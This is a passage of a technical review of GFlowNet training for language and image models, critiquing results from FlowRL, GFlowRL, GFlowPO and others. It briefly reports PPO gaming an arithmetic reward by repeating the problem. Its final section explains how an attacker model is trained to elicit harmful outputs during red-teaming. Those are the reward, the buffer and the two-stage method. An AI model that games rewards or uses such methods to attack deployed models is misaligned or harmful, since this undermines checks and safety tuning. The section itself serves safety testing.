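The reasoning chain m is a latent, or hidden, variable because the data contain questions and answers but not the steps between them. A chain has high posterior probability if the model would plausibly write it and the correct answer is likely to follow. Sampling such chains is useful when the model answers more reliably after writing out the steps than it does directly.

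### The model's own probability as the reward

Hu and colleagues use the numerator of Bayes' rule as the GFlowNet's reward:

R(m) = π_ref(m|x) × π_ref(e|x, m)

This is the joint probability of the middle and the ending, so the method needs no separate reward model or checker. In the notation of the earlier sections, it is the usual target with β = 1 and r = log π_ref(e|x, m), so a middle's grade is the log-probability the reference model gives the ending that follows it.

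The policy starts as a copy of the language model. Training uses the subtrajectory loss described earlier and changes only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The training samples come from the current policy, the same policy with more or less randomness, and a replay buffer.

The policy's input depends on the task. To fill a gap in a story, the policy receives both the opening and the ending, since both are available at the time of use. In question answering, the answer is unknown at the time of use, so the policy receives only the question, and training uses the known answer to compute the reward. For a new question, the policy generates several chains of thought, the original model generates an answer after each one, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. The new chains are not conditioned on the right answer, so this procedure works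 only if the patterns that led to right answers in training carry over to new questions.

The sampled chains can also improve the model that writes the answers. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tune that model on the chains. This amounts to one round of expectation-maximisation, a standard method that alternates between inferring hidden variables and fitting a model to them.

The reward depends only on the probabilities the language model assigns. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and they had to adjust the reward in two experiments before using it. No pretrained model they tried gave high probability to plausible short stories, so they fine-tuned one on stories. For arithmetic, they put three worked examples before each problem when computing the reward, because the model often gave high probability to incorrect reasoning.

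### Random numbers, sentences and stories

The experiments used GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-J, from 2021. Both are very weak by current standards, so the comparisons between training methods matter more than the absolute scores.

In the random-number test described in the opening section, PPO taught GPT-J to write valid numbers but left them badly skewed. Before training, the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the uniform one was 3.37, about what it would be if the model chose evenly among only three or four of the 101 numbers. GFlowNet training reduced it to 0.0000975. If Hu and colleagues computed the divergence from the 512,000 draws they plot, even a perfectly uniform sampler would be expected to score about 0.0001 by chance, so the remaining error would be indistinguishable from zero.

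This clearly shows that the loss can reach a target distribution, but it is weaker evidence about PPO, because PPO's reward did not favour the uniform distribution. A policy gradient with a suitable entropy bonus would have had the same target as the GFlowNet.

The second experiment's target is π_ref(m|x)^(1/T), rescaled to sum to 1, with a temperature T below 1 to favour sentences that are likely under the model. Generation programs usually apply the temperature to each token instead, which gives a different distribution. Suppose a sentence can begin with A or B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Ten equally likely sentences follow A, while B leads to one sentence 90% of the time and to another 10%. The most likely sentence begins with B and has probability 0.36, compared with 0.06 for each sentence that begins with A. At T = 0.5, 22% of sentences begin with A under the sentence-level target,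 but 69% do with per-token temperature.

Hu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL on this target, using 1,000 prompts of one to three sentences from web pages. They drew eight continuations per prompt, recorded the likelihood of the best one, and measured variety as the average distance between the sentences' embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning). At lower temperatures, the GFlowNet found likelier sentences than diverse beam search, the best standard method. Diverse beam search keeps several partial sentences and extends the most promising ones while penalising similarity. When it kept five times as many, it did about as well as the GFlowNet on likelihood, but its output was still clearly less varied.

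Likelihood is an imperfect measure of how good a continuation is. Each extra token lowers a sentence's probability, so the target favours short sentences. For example, one of the GFlowNet's published samples is "Please share."

The third experiment used ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories. Given the first three sentences and the last, the model had to write the fourth. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. They evaluated the generated sentences with BERTScore, which measures how close each is in meaning to the original, and BLEU-4, which counts the word sequences they share. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the finished stories from 1 to 5.

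| Method | BERTScore | BLEU-4 | GPT-4 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.081 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.094 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| GFlowNet | 0.184 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The original sentences received a rating of 4.3. In the last sentence of one test story, a lonely man's "decision made him happy". He gets a puppy in the original, and in one sample the GFlowNet wrote "He decided to get a dog for his family." Other samples fit less well. Before the ending "He drank a warm beer instead", the GFlowNet once wrote "He decided to stop drinking beer."

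In the published samples, the prompted and supervised models often wrote more than one sentence and broke off in the middle of the next, while the GFlowNet mostly wrote a single complete sentence. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap, because learning where to stop would raise all three scores even without better use of the ending. The GPT-4 rating may also be biased, because GPT-4's instructions included a sample story with the lowest score, and the supervised model had written that story's broken-off fourth sentence for a test story.

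### Classifying reviews through a hidden reason

The fourth task was to decide whether a sentence about a film is objective or subjective. GPT-J got 51.7% right without any examples, which is barely better than guessing. Hu and colleagues had the policy complete the phrase "This review is …" with a reason of up to five tokens, and the original model then gave the label. They did this with ten reasons per review and chose the final label by a vote among the results. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

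| Method | 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet without a seeded buffer | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

The GFlowNet was clearly better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 labels. With 50, it was slightly worse, and combining the two gave almost the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning alone.

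The last row shows how much the results depended on the replay buffer. Before training, Hu and colleagues filled it with candidate reasons they had prompted the language model to suggest. Without these, the GFlowNet did no better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 labels and much worse with 50. Using the reasons is legitimate because they required no human effort, but the GFlowNet's advantage comes from the loss and the seeded buffer together. Voting contributed much less, as dropping it reduced accuracy by only one to three points when the buffer was not seeded.

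Calling these reasons chains of thought would be an exaggeration, because they mostly restate the category in words that the model can link to a label more easily. After training on 50 labels, the most common reasons for objective sentences were phrases such as "about a factual event". For subjective sentences, "about a movie review" and "about the movie experience" made up more than half of the reasons.

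### Arithmetic with a calculator

In the fifth task, GPT-J had to add and subtract three or four small numbers step by step. Hu and colleagues also tested it on problems with five numbers, which it had not seen in training. Whenever the model wrote an equals sign, a calculator worked out the expression before it, but only for two numbers at a time. For 9 + 4 − 8, the model therefore had to write "9 + 4 =", receive 13, and continue with "13 − 8 =".

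The training data consisted of 1,000 problems with answers but no working. Hu and colleagues also placed 50 problems with worked solutions in the GFlowNet's replay buffer at the start. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
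| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions in the buffer | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 10 worked solutions in the buffer | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, none in the buffer | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

The GFlowNet beat PPO by a wide margin, but PPO apparently had no worked solutions to learn from. The appendix lists PPO's batch size, learning rate, clipping range and KL coefficient but no demonstrations, and an on-policy method has no buffer to put them in. Without demonstrations, the GFlowNet did worse than PPO at all three lengths. Hu and colleagues suggest that finding good working from scratch is too hard an exploration problem. A fairer test would have started PPO from the supervised model, which already solved 72% of the three-number problems.

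The results still show an advantage for off-policy training, since a GFlowNet can learn directly from a handful of demonstrations. It also did far better than supervised fine-tuning on problems with four and five numbers, so it probably learned more than how to copy the worked solutions. Its remaining errors were mostly dropped numbers in long problems and miscopied numbers or signs. Hu and colleagues suspect that working with these errors gets about as high a reward as correct working.

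PPO failed because it learned to write strings that earned high rewards but never used the calculator. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, it repeated the problem. The logarithm of the reward was −2.39 for the repetition and −11.72 for the correct working, so the repetition's reward was about 11,000 times higher. In the two other published examples, the factors are about 900 and 2 million.

Hu and colleagues attribute the GFlowNet's success to matching the whole distribution instead of a single mode. But a policy that matched this target would write the repetition 11,000 times as often as the correct working. The GFlowNet must therefore not have matched its target, most likely because the demonstrations kept its training samples near correct solutions. This matters for the later question of whether these methods resist flawed rewards.

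### Searching for prompts

*GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since applied GFlowNet losses to mathematical reasoning, red-teaming and writing prompts for image generators. The paper's own method treats the instruction given to a language model as the hidden variable. A prompt-writer model proposes instructions, and a target model uses each one to try to solve a small set of training examples. The aim is to find an instruction that also works on new examples.

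Call the instruction q. The posterior would multiply the reference model's probability of writing q by the probability that the target model gives to all the correct answers. Cho and colleagues sampled 1,000 instructions for each of six tasks and found that this second factor predicted test accuracy less well than the number of correct training answers did. They therefore use

R(q) = ( ε + number of correct answers with q ) × π_ref(q|M)

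Here ε is a small constant that keeps the reward above zero. M is the meta-prompt, the text given to the prompt-writer, which contains some examples and a request for an instruction.

This change makes the reward much less sensitive to accuracy. Apart from ε, the count is proportional to the chance of getting one randomly chosen training example right, so the formula conditions on a single success instead of on all of them. An instruction with 16 correct answers gets only twice the weight of one with 8. If both are 50 tokens long and the reference model assigns each token of the better one 10% less probability, the better instruction is about 200 times less likely under that model, and the target distribution would produce it about a hundredth as often as the other. This matters less here than in other applications, because the search needs only one good instruction and the program stores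 the best it has seen.

Training uses trajectory balance with a smoothed batch average for log Z, since learning Z proved unstable. Half of the samples are new and half come from a replay buffer. Testing an instruction takes a lot of compute because the target model has to answer all the training examples, so the buffer stores the number of correct answers along with each instruction.

At every step, the program also rewrites the meta-prompt to include two random instructions from the buffer and one of the five best so far. This "dynamic memory" steers the search toward promising instructions. It also changes π_ref(q|M), so the policy's training target does not stay fixed.

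With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model in both roles, GFlowPO averaged 78.7% on six text classification datasets. Two methods that train the prompt-writer, one with GRPO and the other with PPO, averaged 76.0% and 75.8%. On 24 tasks in which the model had to infer a rule from examples, GFlowPO averaged 65.0% and the next-best method 57.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GFlowPO scored 55.6% and the best alternative 56.3%.

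An ablation on ten text-generation tasks separates the two main components.

| Training samples | Without dynamic memory | With dynamic memory |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Off-policy | 75.2 | 80.2 |

The memory added 3.6 to 5.0 points and off-policy training added 0.8 to 2.2, so more of the improvement came from showing the prompt-writer its earlier successes than from learning on old samples. The PPO-based method uses nearly the same meta-prompt but has no such memory, so GFlowPO's lead over it reflects both the memory and the off-policy training.

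### Building text from phrases

All the methods so far write one token at a time, so each text can be built in only one way and the backward policy is trivial. Xue, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Flow of Spans*, argue that this leaves much of what GFlowNets offer unused. Their model, FoSS, can add either a single word or a whole phrase from retrieved documents, so it can write the text ABCD by adding CD to AB, or by adding C and then D.

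The backward policy now divides the credit for a text among its possible last phrases, in equal shares. The reward combines two scores of the finished text:

R = p_LM^α × p_PM^(1−α)

The first score is the text's probability under a language model. The second comes from a preference model trained to tell human writing from the policy's output. Both scores depend only on the words, so the reward is the same however FoSS divided the text into phrases. Training uses the policy's own samples, a replay buffer and human-written sentences. A program cuts the human-written sentences into phrases at random so that the same sentence can appear with different divisions.

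Xue and colleagues tested FoSS on continuing Wikipedia articles and re-ran Hu and colleagues' method with the same reward. Most of the models started from GPT-2. Xue's team measured quality with MAUVE, which compares the overall distribution of generated text with that of human text; higher scores are better.

| Method | Copies phrases | GFlowNet training | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | No | No | 23.43 |
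| CoG | Yes | No | 26.14 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | No | Yes | 29.61 |
| FoSS | Yes | Yes | 31.65 |

GFlowNet training was associated with a gain of about six points for each kind of model, while phrases added two to three points. The six-point gain includes the effect of the reward, because the models without GFlowNet training never learned from the preference model.

Xue and colleagues attribute the last two points to the multiple routes. Their ablation doesn't isolate this effect, because it removes the phrases altogether, along with the text retrieved from human authors. Copying human phrases could raise MAUVE by itself, as it did for CoG. A better test would keep the phrases but allow only one division of each sentence. GPT-4's judgements also conflict with MAUVE about Hu and colleagues' older method. On Wikipedia text, GPT-4 preferred FoSS to that method in 55% of comparisons and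 the reverse in 16%, a larger lead than FoSS had over fine-tuned GPT-2 (53% to 28%). On legal text, however, FoSS had the larger lead over GPT-2.

### Image diffusion models

Diffusion models fit the GFlowNet framework more naturally than language models do. Each partly cleaned image is a state, and each small reduction in noise is an action. Many routes lead to the same finished image, so the model has a real backward policy, which is the process that adds the noise back. In *Improved off-policy training of diffusion samplers*, Sendera, Kim and colleagues use trajectory balance to train such models to match a given probability formula without example data. They found that losses on parts of a trajectory offered little benefit over losses on the whole trajectory and took more computation to train. Searching near good samples and storing the results in a replay buffer improved sample quality.

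*Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, using rewards from networks that predict human ratings of images. The target multiplies the pretrained model's probability by the reward raised to a power, the same form as the target for language models. Without the pretrained model's probability in the target, fine-tuning could produce images that score well but no longer look natural.

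Unlike text, images have continuous pixel values, so a reward network's gradient shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the score. The method uses this gradient by differentiating the detailed-balance condition with respect to the image. The pretrained and fine-tuned models share the same noising process, so comparing them cancels the backward policy. Without the differentiation, multiplying the resulting conditions over all the steps gives relative trajectory balance, the loss that Deleu and colleagues equated with Trust-PCL.

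## Reasoning tasks with checkable answers

A program can often check the answer to a mathematics or programming problem by comparing it with a known result or by running the code on tests. The reward is then usually 0 or 1. GFlowNet losses and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same target distribution, so any advantage of GFlowNet losses on reasoning tasks has to be shown in training runs. Most of the evidence comes from two papers that share authors.

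### Why several routes to an answer are worth keeping

A model that can solve problems in several ways should benefit more from repeated attempts. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a policy solves a problem with probability p and the attempts are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose one policy always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but pass@16 is 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second.

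The pass@k formula doesn't measure how varied the attempts are. If the policy can already prove a theorem every time, ten different proofs of it add nothing to pass@k. Variety raises pass@k only if an unusual approach works on problems where the usual one fails.

Variety can also help during training. GRPO without a KL penalty learns nothing from a group of responses that are all wrong. If a policy solves a hard problem 5% of the time, a group of eight contains a right answer about a third of the time. If training on other problems then makes the successful approach ten times rarer, only about one group in 25 contains a right answer.

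A wider range of methods might also transfer better to unfamiliar subjects, but the evidence is limited. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on two question sets from other fields. On MMLU, FlowRL scored 72.13%, PPO 72.10% and GRPO 71.87%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, FlowRL scored 36.87%, PPO 33.84% and GRPO 33.08%. The most widely used version of GPQA has 198 questions, which fits the FlowRL and PPO scores, so FlowRL's lead over PPO is probably six questions.

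### From Flow of Reasoning to GFlowRL

Flow of Reasoning (Yu et al., 2025) used trajectory balance to train language models for "divergent reasoning" from very few examples. In Liu and colleagues' later comparison, it averaged 29.53% on six mathematics benchmarks, below GRPO's 32.48%. That comparison used a general model and a large training set, far from the setting the method was designed for.

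Zhu and colleagues moved to this larger setting with FlowRL in September 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the DAPO collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the problems collected for the coding model DeepCoder. They compared FlowRL with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE that normalises advantages across the whole batch.

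GFlowRL followed in July 2026. The table shows its results and FlowRL's for the two 7-billion-parameter models. The figures are percentages, averaged over 16 attempts per problem unless marked pass@16. The exception is the Codeforces rating, which is on the scale used for human competitors.

| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, pass@16 | Codeforces rating | HumanEval+ |
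|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.02 | 30.68 | 49.46 | 887 | 80.90 |
| GRPO | 32.48 | 32.75 | 52.32 | 1314 | 80.13 |
| PPO | 31.98 | 35.10 | 54.48 | 1403 | 82.32 |
| FlowRL | 35.63 | 37.43 | 56.27 | 1549 | 83.28 |
| GFlowRL | 40.92 | 38.62 | 58.06 | 1646 | 84.93 |

FlowRL's abstract claims gains in mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO. Those figures are for the 32-billion-parameter model, which averaged 48.39% with FlowRL. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains are 3.2 points over GRPO and 3.7 over PPO. PPO also beat GRPO on every programming measure in the table, so it is the stronger baseline for programming.

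Liu and colleagues also trained larger models. With 14 billion parameters, GFlowRL reached a Codeforces rating of 2048, compared with 1904 for FlowRL and 1936 for DeepCoder. They point out that this is above OpenAI's o1 (1891) and close to o3-mini (2073). However, o3-mini was about a year and a half old by then.

The gains were smaller on two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. On the 30-billion-parameter model, the mathematics average was 74.52% before training, 75.78% after GRPO and 78.32% after GFlowRL. On the 235-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were 81.29%, 82.40% and 83.35%. A GPU shortage limited GFlowRL to 30 training steps on the larger model, compared with 100 for GRPO. FlowRL failed to converge on either model.

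### Where the mathematics gains come from

The overall averages don't show that results differ between two groups of benchmarks. The next table averages the published scores separately for three competition exams (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023) and for the other three sets (MATH-500, Minerva and Olympiad).

| Method | Three exams, 7B | Other three, 7B | Three exams, 32B | Other three, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
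| Before training | 12.4 | 33.6 | 11.8 | 33.6 |
| GRPO | 29.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| PPO | 26.7 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 45.3 |
| FlowRL | 26.9 | 44.3 | 39.9 | 56.9 |
| GFlowRL | 31.6 | 50.3 | 39.7 | 61.1 |

On the exams, FlowRL scores lower than GRPO at 7 billion parameters, and both FlowRL and GFlowRL score lower than PPO at 32 billion. Nearly all of their advantage comes from the other three sets.

The form of the answers may explain why the gains are large on one group and small on the other. AIME and AMC answers are whole numbers, as are the answers in the DAPO training set, while the other three sets also ask for fractions, formulas and decimals. A policy trained hard on whole-number answers may start giving other answers in a form that the grader rejects. This explanation is simpler than one based on keeping more routes to a solution, because it is hard to see why that would help one group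 so much more than the other.

The baseline results are consistent with this explanation. At 32 billion parameters, GRPO raised the AMC score from 28.59% to 76.87% but lowered the Minerva score from 26.99% to 18.95%. A model that has improved so much at competition mathematics has probably not become worse at the scientific calculations in Minerva. If the explanation is right, the GFlowNet methods still helped, since they improved the model without this side effect. But the benefit would come mostly from staying closer to the original model's behavior, rather than from finding more ways to solve a problem. Grading a sample of the rejected answers by hand would show whether the explanation is right.

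FlowRL's responses were also longer, averaging about 2,000 tokens by step 100, compared with about 1,200 for GRPO. FlowRL therefore used more computation for the same number of attempts.

### Were the baselines well tuned?

Liu and colleagues report the same 7-billion-parameter scores for GRPO, PPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL as the FlowRL paper, to the second decimal on every mathematics benchmark. New runs with random sampling couldn't match so exactly, so they must have taken the scores from that paper. The matching scores therefore don't confirm FlowRL's accuracy.

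It also means that GFlowRL's 8.4-point lead over GRPO comes from runs with different settings. Zhu and colleagues used 8 responses per prompt and the standard recipes of veRL, a public training library. GFlowRL used 16 responses, filtered groups by accuracy and penalised overlong responses, and GRPO could have used all of these settings too. Liu and colleagues list them as common to GFlowRL, FlowRL and GRPO, but the copied runs can't have had them all. The two teams also sampled test answers with different amounts of randomness. That probably matters less, because when Zhu and colleagues repeated their tests at a higher temperature, each trained model's average changed by less than one point.

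Results from another group suggest that the GRPO baseline was weak. It scored 57.05% on MATH-500, only 2.6 points above the untrained model, while FlowRL scored 66.96% and GFlowRL 76.89%. In the asynchronous-training experiments described earlier, Huang and colleagues' synchronous policy gradient reached 72.0% on the same benchmark, apparently also with Qwen2.5-7B. They used different training problems, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the 15-point gap between the two ordinary policy gradients is larger than GFlowRL's average lead over GRPO.

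FlowRL's results depended heavily on tuning. When Zhu and colleagues tripled β from 1/15 to 1/5, its average accuracy fell from 35.63% to 31.34%, below GRPO's. A larger β makes the target flatter and allows more variety, so variety alone evidently does not produce the accuracy. Without the clipped importance ratio, which it borrows from PPO, FlowRL averaged only 26.71%.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. FlowRL scored 12.79%, 15.41% and 10.49% on AIME 2024 with one, three and five layers in the network that estimates log Z. Zhu and colleagues describe the effect of depth as minimal, but the 4.9-point range is more than twice FlowRL's 1.9-point lead over GRPO on that exam. Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so that lead is about half a problem. When they averaged 64 attempts per problem instead of 16, the lead on AIME 2024 shrank to 0.3 points and GRPO moved ahead on AIME 2025.

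This noise also makes the dispute over log Z harder to settle. Zhu and colleagues found that removing the network that learns log Z lowered the AIME 2024 score to 9.79%. In the noise experiment discussed earlier, random values did as well as learned ones at 7 billion parameters, but at 32 billion they lowered FlowRL's average on the six benchmarks from 48.39% to 44.73%. Neither paper reports the spread over repeated training runs, so any of these differences could be due to variation between runs.

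Two comparisons deserve more weight. DeepCoder is an outside project's improved version of GRPO, and Liu and colleagues trained GFlowRL from the same starting model on the same problems, for 400 steps instead of 600. GFlowRL's lead of 112 rating points is therefore over a baseline that another team had a reason to tune. The mixture-of-experts results are also useful because Zhu and colleagues never tested those models, so the GRPO scores can't come from their paper. GFlowRL leads GRPO by 2.5 points on one model and 1.0 on the other. These models started from much higher scores, which leaves less room for improvement, but their results probably indicate the gain over GRPO under similar conditions better than the 8.4-point figure does.

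### What the diversity scores measure

Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the diversity of 16 attempts at each AIME problem on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that at least 14 attempts use essentially the same approach, and a score of 4 means that the most common approach accounts for only four to six. People rated the same attempts on a scale from 1 to 3. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with a judge they call "GPT-o4-mini", which could mean either GPT-4o-mini or o4-mini.

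| Method | Zhu and colleagues, model judge (1–5) | Zhu and colleagues, human raters (1–3) | Liu and colleagues, model judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 1.11 | 1.10 | – |
| GRPO | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| PPO | 1.31 | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| FlowRL | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.64 |
| GFlowRL | – | – | 3.93 |

The gap between the GFlowNet methods and the others is too large to be explained by chance variation in the judge's scores. Liu and colleagues report a variance of about 0.53 over five runs and say that GFlowRL's lead of 2.7 points over GRPO and PPO is five times that. They should have compared the lead with the standard deviation, which is about 0.73, but it is still nearly four times as large. Smaller differences are less reliable, since GRPO and PPO rank in opposite orders in the two papers.

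The human ratings support the model judge's ranking, but how varied FlowRL's attempts appear depends on the rater and the scale. Human raters gave them an average of 2.45, which falls between moderate and high diversity on their scale, while the model judge gave them 2.28, which is close to "low" on its scale.

A more serious problem is that the scores cover all attempts, including wrong ones. The judge is asked about "the DIVERSITY of the attempted approaches", and its instructions never mention correctness. The trained 7-billion-parameter models solve AIME problems about 8% to 14% of the time, so only one or two of 16 attempts are right on average. If the judged attempts came from these models, the scores mostly measure variety among wrong attempts. A policy that tried many different wrong approaches would score well. Supporting the claim that these methods preserve several routes to the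 right answer would require scoring only correct attempts, on problems that the policy solves often enough to have several.

The judge also has instructions to look for even subtle differences, and longer responses contain more of them. Neither comparison includes the model before training, so the scores can't show whether FlowRL and GFlowRL preserve, reduce or increase its variety.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with one AIME problem, about the smallest sphere that can hold any box with a given surface area and volume. The GRPO attempt applies the same inequality three times and reaches a contradiction. The FlowRL attempt sets two of the box's sides equal, solves a cubic equation and gets the right answer. The example includes only one attempt from each method, so it shows that FlowRL's succeeded and GRPO's failed, but not that FlowRL found several solutions.

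They also present the spread of rewards during training as evidence of exploration, and report that it stayed higher for FlowRL than for GRPO. In their figures for the 32-billion-parameter model, however, FlowRL's spread was higher at steps 100, 150 and 245 but lower at steps 50 and 200. Even a consistently higher spread would be poor evidence that the model tried more varied approaches, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the spread depends only on the proportion of right answers.

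Liu and colleagues also tested the methods on an artificial target, a mixture of three separate bumps in 100 dimensions. After 100 steps, GRPO fitted it best. After 500 steps, GRPO had begun to collapse onto one bump, GFlowRL covered several, and FlowRL was still producing nearly uniform samples. FlowRL's result shows that a policy can look diverse simply because it hasn't learned much yet. GRPO was maximising reward, which doesn't require covering all three bumps, so a policy gradient with a suitable entropy bonus would have been a fairer comparison.

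The theory doesn't explain GFlowRL's high score either. Its published clipping settings may make the method similar to ordinary reward-based training. If so, the extra variety may come from the larger groups or the filtering, but no experiment has separated their effects from those of the loss.

### Does pass@k rise too?

On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL's pass@16 is 5.7 points higher than GRPO's and its average accuracy is 5.9 points higher, so both methods gain about the same from extra attempts. If GFlowRL solved a wider range of problems at a given level of accuracy, we would expect its lead to grow with the number of attempts. REINFORCE++ gained the most from extra attempts, going from an average of 30.46% to a pass@16 of 52.68%, although it had the lowest diversity score in mathematics. The programming and mathematics results come from different models, but they still give reason not to treat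 the judge's diversity score as a substitute for pass@k.

The mathematics tables give only averages, although 16 attempts per problem are enough to calculate pass@16. Pass@k would be more informative at larger values of k, and Ritter and colleagues tested OAPL with up to 256 attempts.

Liu and colleagues also compared their 14-billion-parameter model with DeepCoder on 408 Codeforces problems, with 16 attempts each.

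| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Only GFlowRL solves it | 108 |
| Only DeepCoder solves it | 2 |
| Both solve it | 149 |
| Neither solves it | 149 |

This gives a pass@16 of 63% for GFlowRL and 37% for DeepCoder, a surprisingly large gap for two models only 112 rating points apart. The published examples suggest a fault in the test. One problem asks how many numbers in a range have at least k multiples in the same range, which takes one division and one subtraction to answer. GFlowRL solved it in 93% of attempts and DeepCoder in none, because DeepCoder produced no program that could run. In another example, DeepCoder's output is unfinished reasoning. A model with a rating above 1900 should solve the first problem easily, so many of DeepCoder's responses may have been cut off before the code, or the program that extracts the code may have missed it. Until this is ruled out, the comparison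 is weak evidence of how many problems each model can solve.

### Rewards for single steps, and models that see images

FlowRL and GFlowRL give each response one reward, so every token shares the credit. In *Accurate and Diverse LLM Mathematical Reasoning via Automated PRM-Guided GFlowNets* (2025), Younsi and colleagues instead treat each reasoning step as one GFlowNet action. A process reward model, a network trained to grade partial solutions, scores each step. These scores provide feedback on unfinished solutions, which have no answer to check. Treating steps as actions also reduces the number of actions from thousands of tokens to a few steps. However, a learned grader can make errors that a comparison with the known answer cannot, so the method loses the main advantage of these tasks.

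*GFlowVLM* (2025) applies GFlowNet losses to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. In card games and simulated household tasks, the model receives an image of the scene, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action. Different sequences of actions can reach the same goal in these tasks, so distinct solutions are easier to define than they are for written proofs.

### Replication and use by frontier laboratories

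GFlowRL is not an independent replication of FlowRL, because Xiaodong Liu, who led GFlowRL, and Jianfeng Gao co-wrote both papers, and GFlowRL reuses FlowRL's scores. The nearest independent evidence in the work described so far comes from Bartoldson and colleagues and from Fawkes and Hartford, who also trained language models on mathematics with trajectory balance. Their results support the claim that the loss can train such models, but neither group repeated the diversity comparison with GRPO.

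Liu and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, but their experiments use Qwen and DeepSeek models. They describe the dominant approaches, PPO, GRPO and the method behind Kimi k1.5, as all reward-maximising. To their knowledge, nobody had previously used a GFlowNet-style method to train a mixture-of-experts model stably at this scale. They therefore knew of no published frontier model trained this way, though a laboratory could be using such a method without saying so. The closest documented case is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Its training uses the same kind of squared loss but, as explained earlier, repeated rounds push the model toward the highest reward.

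## Automated red-teaming and safety tuning

Before releasing a language model, developers red-team it by searching for prompts that lead it to give harmful responses. They then fine-tune the model to refuse those prompts, which is one form of safety tuning. The search has to cover many kinds of failure, because tuning on a thousand rewordings of one request may leave unrelated weaknesses in place. In mathematics, by contrast, one correct solution is enough.

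In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes a prompt and the tested model answers it. The reward is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is harmful. Training the attacker only to maximise this reward gives it no incentive to look for other prompts once it has found one that works, and small rewordings of that prompt usually work too. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that an attacker trained with REINFORCE ended up writing almost the same prompt every time.

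### A reward for harm and fluency

Lee and colleagues trained the attacker as a GFlowNet instead. If q is a test prompt, a the tested model's answer and h(q, a) the classifier's probability that the answer is harmful, their reward is

R(q) = exp( (1/β) E[ log h(q, a) ] ) × π_ref(q)^(1/γ)

The program estimates the average from five answers. The second factor favours natural text, because simple filters can catch gibberish. Lee and colleagues set γ to 1, which gives the usual target distribution with the average of log h as the reward r. They set β to 0.1, so a prompt whose answers score 0.9 gets about 357 times the weight of an equally fluent prompt whose answers score 0.5.

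The attacker is a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, already fine-tuned on 3,003 harmful requests from public datasets. In the first stage, it trains with trajectory balance on a mixture of new prompts and prompts from a replay buffer. A single trainable log Z is adequate because the attacker always starts from an empty context and so has only one target distribution. During training, the program saves every prompt whose harm and fluency scores both exceed fixed thresholds.

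The second stage discards the trained GFlowNet. It takes the attacker from before the first stage and trains it on the saved prompts by maximum likelihood.

### Why the second stage was needed

The first stage alone worked well against GPT-2 and Dolly, which had little safety training. Its success rate dropped sharply against safety-tuned models, probably because few prompts received a high reward.

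The two temperatures, β and γ, were also hard to set. Lee and colleagues give three grammatical test prompts whose answers all scored above 0.9 for harm. The reference model assigns the shortest prompt a probability more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others, mostly because every extra word lowers a text's probability, so the target distribution would almost never produce the two longer prompts. A smaller β would give more weight to harm, but it would also make the attacker more likely to produce odd text that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful.

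The reward is also noisy because the tested model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With fresh samples, the errors average out over many updates. But the buffer stores each prompt's estimated reward, so a prompt that happened to get five bad answers keeps its inflated score whenever training reuses it.

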